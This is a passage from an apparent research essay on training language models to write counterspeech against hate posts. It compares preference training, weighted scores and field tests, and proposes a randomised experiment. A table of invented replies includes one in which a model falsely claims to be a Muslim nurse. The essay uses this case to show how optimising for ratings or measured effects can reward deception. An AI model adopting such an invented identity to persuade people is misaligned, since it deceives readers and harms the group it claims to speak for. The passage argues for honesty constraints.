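The two-objective model made the news articles more engaging without significantly increasing polarisation. It mostly changed features that strongly affect polarisation but have less effect on engagement, such as provocative language. Giving polarisation more weight made the articles less polarising but also less engaging. The study shows that DPO can balance two ratings, but it didn't test whether DPO can balance a rating against what readers do.

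If a developer makes truth one part of a weighted score, a large enough good effect can make up for a lie. A minimum standard for truth prevents this.

### Five invented replies

Suppose a model has written five replies to a post claiming that Muslims never help anyone else. Each effect below is the difference from sending no reply, and we assume the developer knows these effects exactly.

| Reply | Raters' score (1–5) | Change in later hateful posts per person | Meets minimum standards |
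|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim to be a Muslim nurse whom the post has frightened | 4.7 | −1.2 | No |
| Sympathy for the author and a call to build bridges | 4.5 | 0 | Yes |
| A link to figures on charitable giving by Muslims | 4.2 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Plain disagreement without evidence | 3.3 | −0.5 | Yes |
| A reminder that friends and family can see the post | 2.8 | −0.8 | Yes |

The nurse comes first on both ratings and effects, so training on either alone, or on any weighted mix of the two, favours her. She also passes a field test that measures only later hate. Training for effects within limits rules her out and favours the reminder.

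If the raters know that a machine wrote the replies, they will presumably give the nurse reply lower ratings. Training on ratings alone then favours the call to build bridges, which has no effect. That reply would fail a field test that requires a benefit. The developer could then test the raters' next choice, the link to figures, but would test the reminder last.

Supporters of training on raters' approval would choose the call to build bridges, or perhaps the link to figures if their rubric stresses correcting falsehoods. Supporters of training on what recipients do would choose the nurse, unless they also measured the harm to real Muslims when people stop believing them. Those who want to limit the methods a reply can use would choose the reminder, though some would object that it works through fear or shame and choose plain disagreement instead.

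In practice, developers have only estimates of the effects. The p-value that Bär and colleagues report for generic warnings implies a standard error of about 0.45 hateful posts, with roughly 530 people per group. At that precision, the reminder would rank above the link to figures in 87% of experiments and above plain disagreement in 75%. The reminder would show a statistically significant benefit in only 43% of experiments, and the link to figures in 10%. Detecting the benefit of the link to figures 80% of the time would take about 9,400 people per group.

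A field test is much more practical if it only has to rule out serious harm, though passing it wouldn't show that the reply does any good. Suppose the developer requires evidence, from a one-sided test at the 5% level, that a reply adds less than one hateful post per person. With 530 people per group, a reply with no effect would pass 72% of the time, and one that added one post per person would pass 5% of the time.

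A developer who has to decide now would probably do best to combine these designs by enforcing minimum standards, using ratings to choose among the replies that meet them, and running a field test to rule out serious harm. Effects should replace ratings as training labels only where an experiment has found a clear difference between kinds of reply.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested either ratings of counterspeech or preference training against what recipients do, but a single design could test both. Researchers would randomly assign each person who posts hate to one of four groups:

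| Group | What the person gets |
|---|---|
| Control | No reply |
| Stock | One of several prewritten messages |
| Before | A reply from the model before preference training |
| After | A reply from the same model after preference training |

The experiment could run as follows:

1. For each post in the last two groups, the model writes two replies under the same instructions and length limit. Reviewers replace any reply that contains a false claim, an insult or an invented identity.
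2. Crowdworkers and members of the group under attack rate both replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them.
3. A random draw decides which of the two replies the researchers send, from an account that says it is a bot.
4. The researchers follow everyone for at least two months. They record deletions, hostile answers, the number and share of hateful posts, and total posting. They choose one main outcome in advance and hand-label a sample of posts from every group to check the classifier.
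5. Separate groups of bystanders and members of the attacked group see the thread with or without the reply. They report how it affects them and whether they would join in.

Comparing the last two groups would show whether preference training changed the effect of the replies. Even if training changed very little, the random draw would show whether ratings predict effects, because chance decides whether a person gets the higher-rated or lower-rated of two replies to their post.

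Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD in later hate would take about 6,300 people per group, or 25,000 in all, which would take more than a year at the pace Bär and colleagues managed. If people's earlier posts explained half of the variation in their later ones, adjusting for them would halve the number of people needed. A null result would still be useful, because the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.035 SD in either direction, ruling out large benefits and harms.

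If the trained model's replies got higher ratings but led to more hate, the experiment would provide the first direct evidence that optimising counterspeech for approval backfires. If the higher-rated replies also led to less hate, developers would have a reason to trust ratings for similar models and platforms. Reviewers would remove lies and insults first, so either result would apply only to choices among honest, civil replies.
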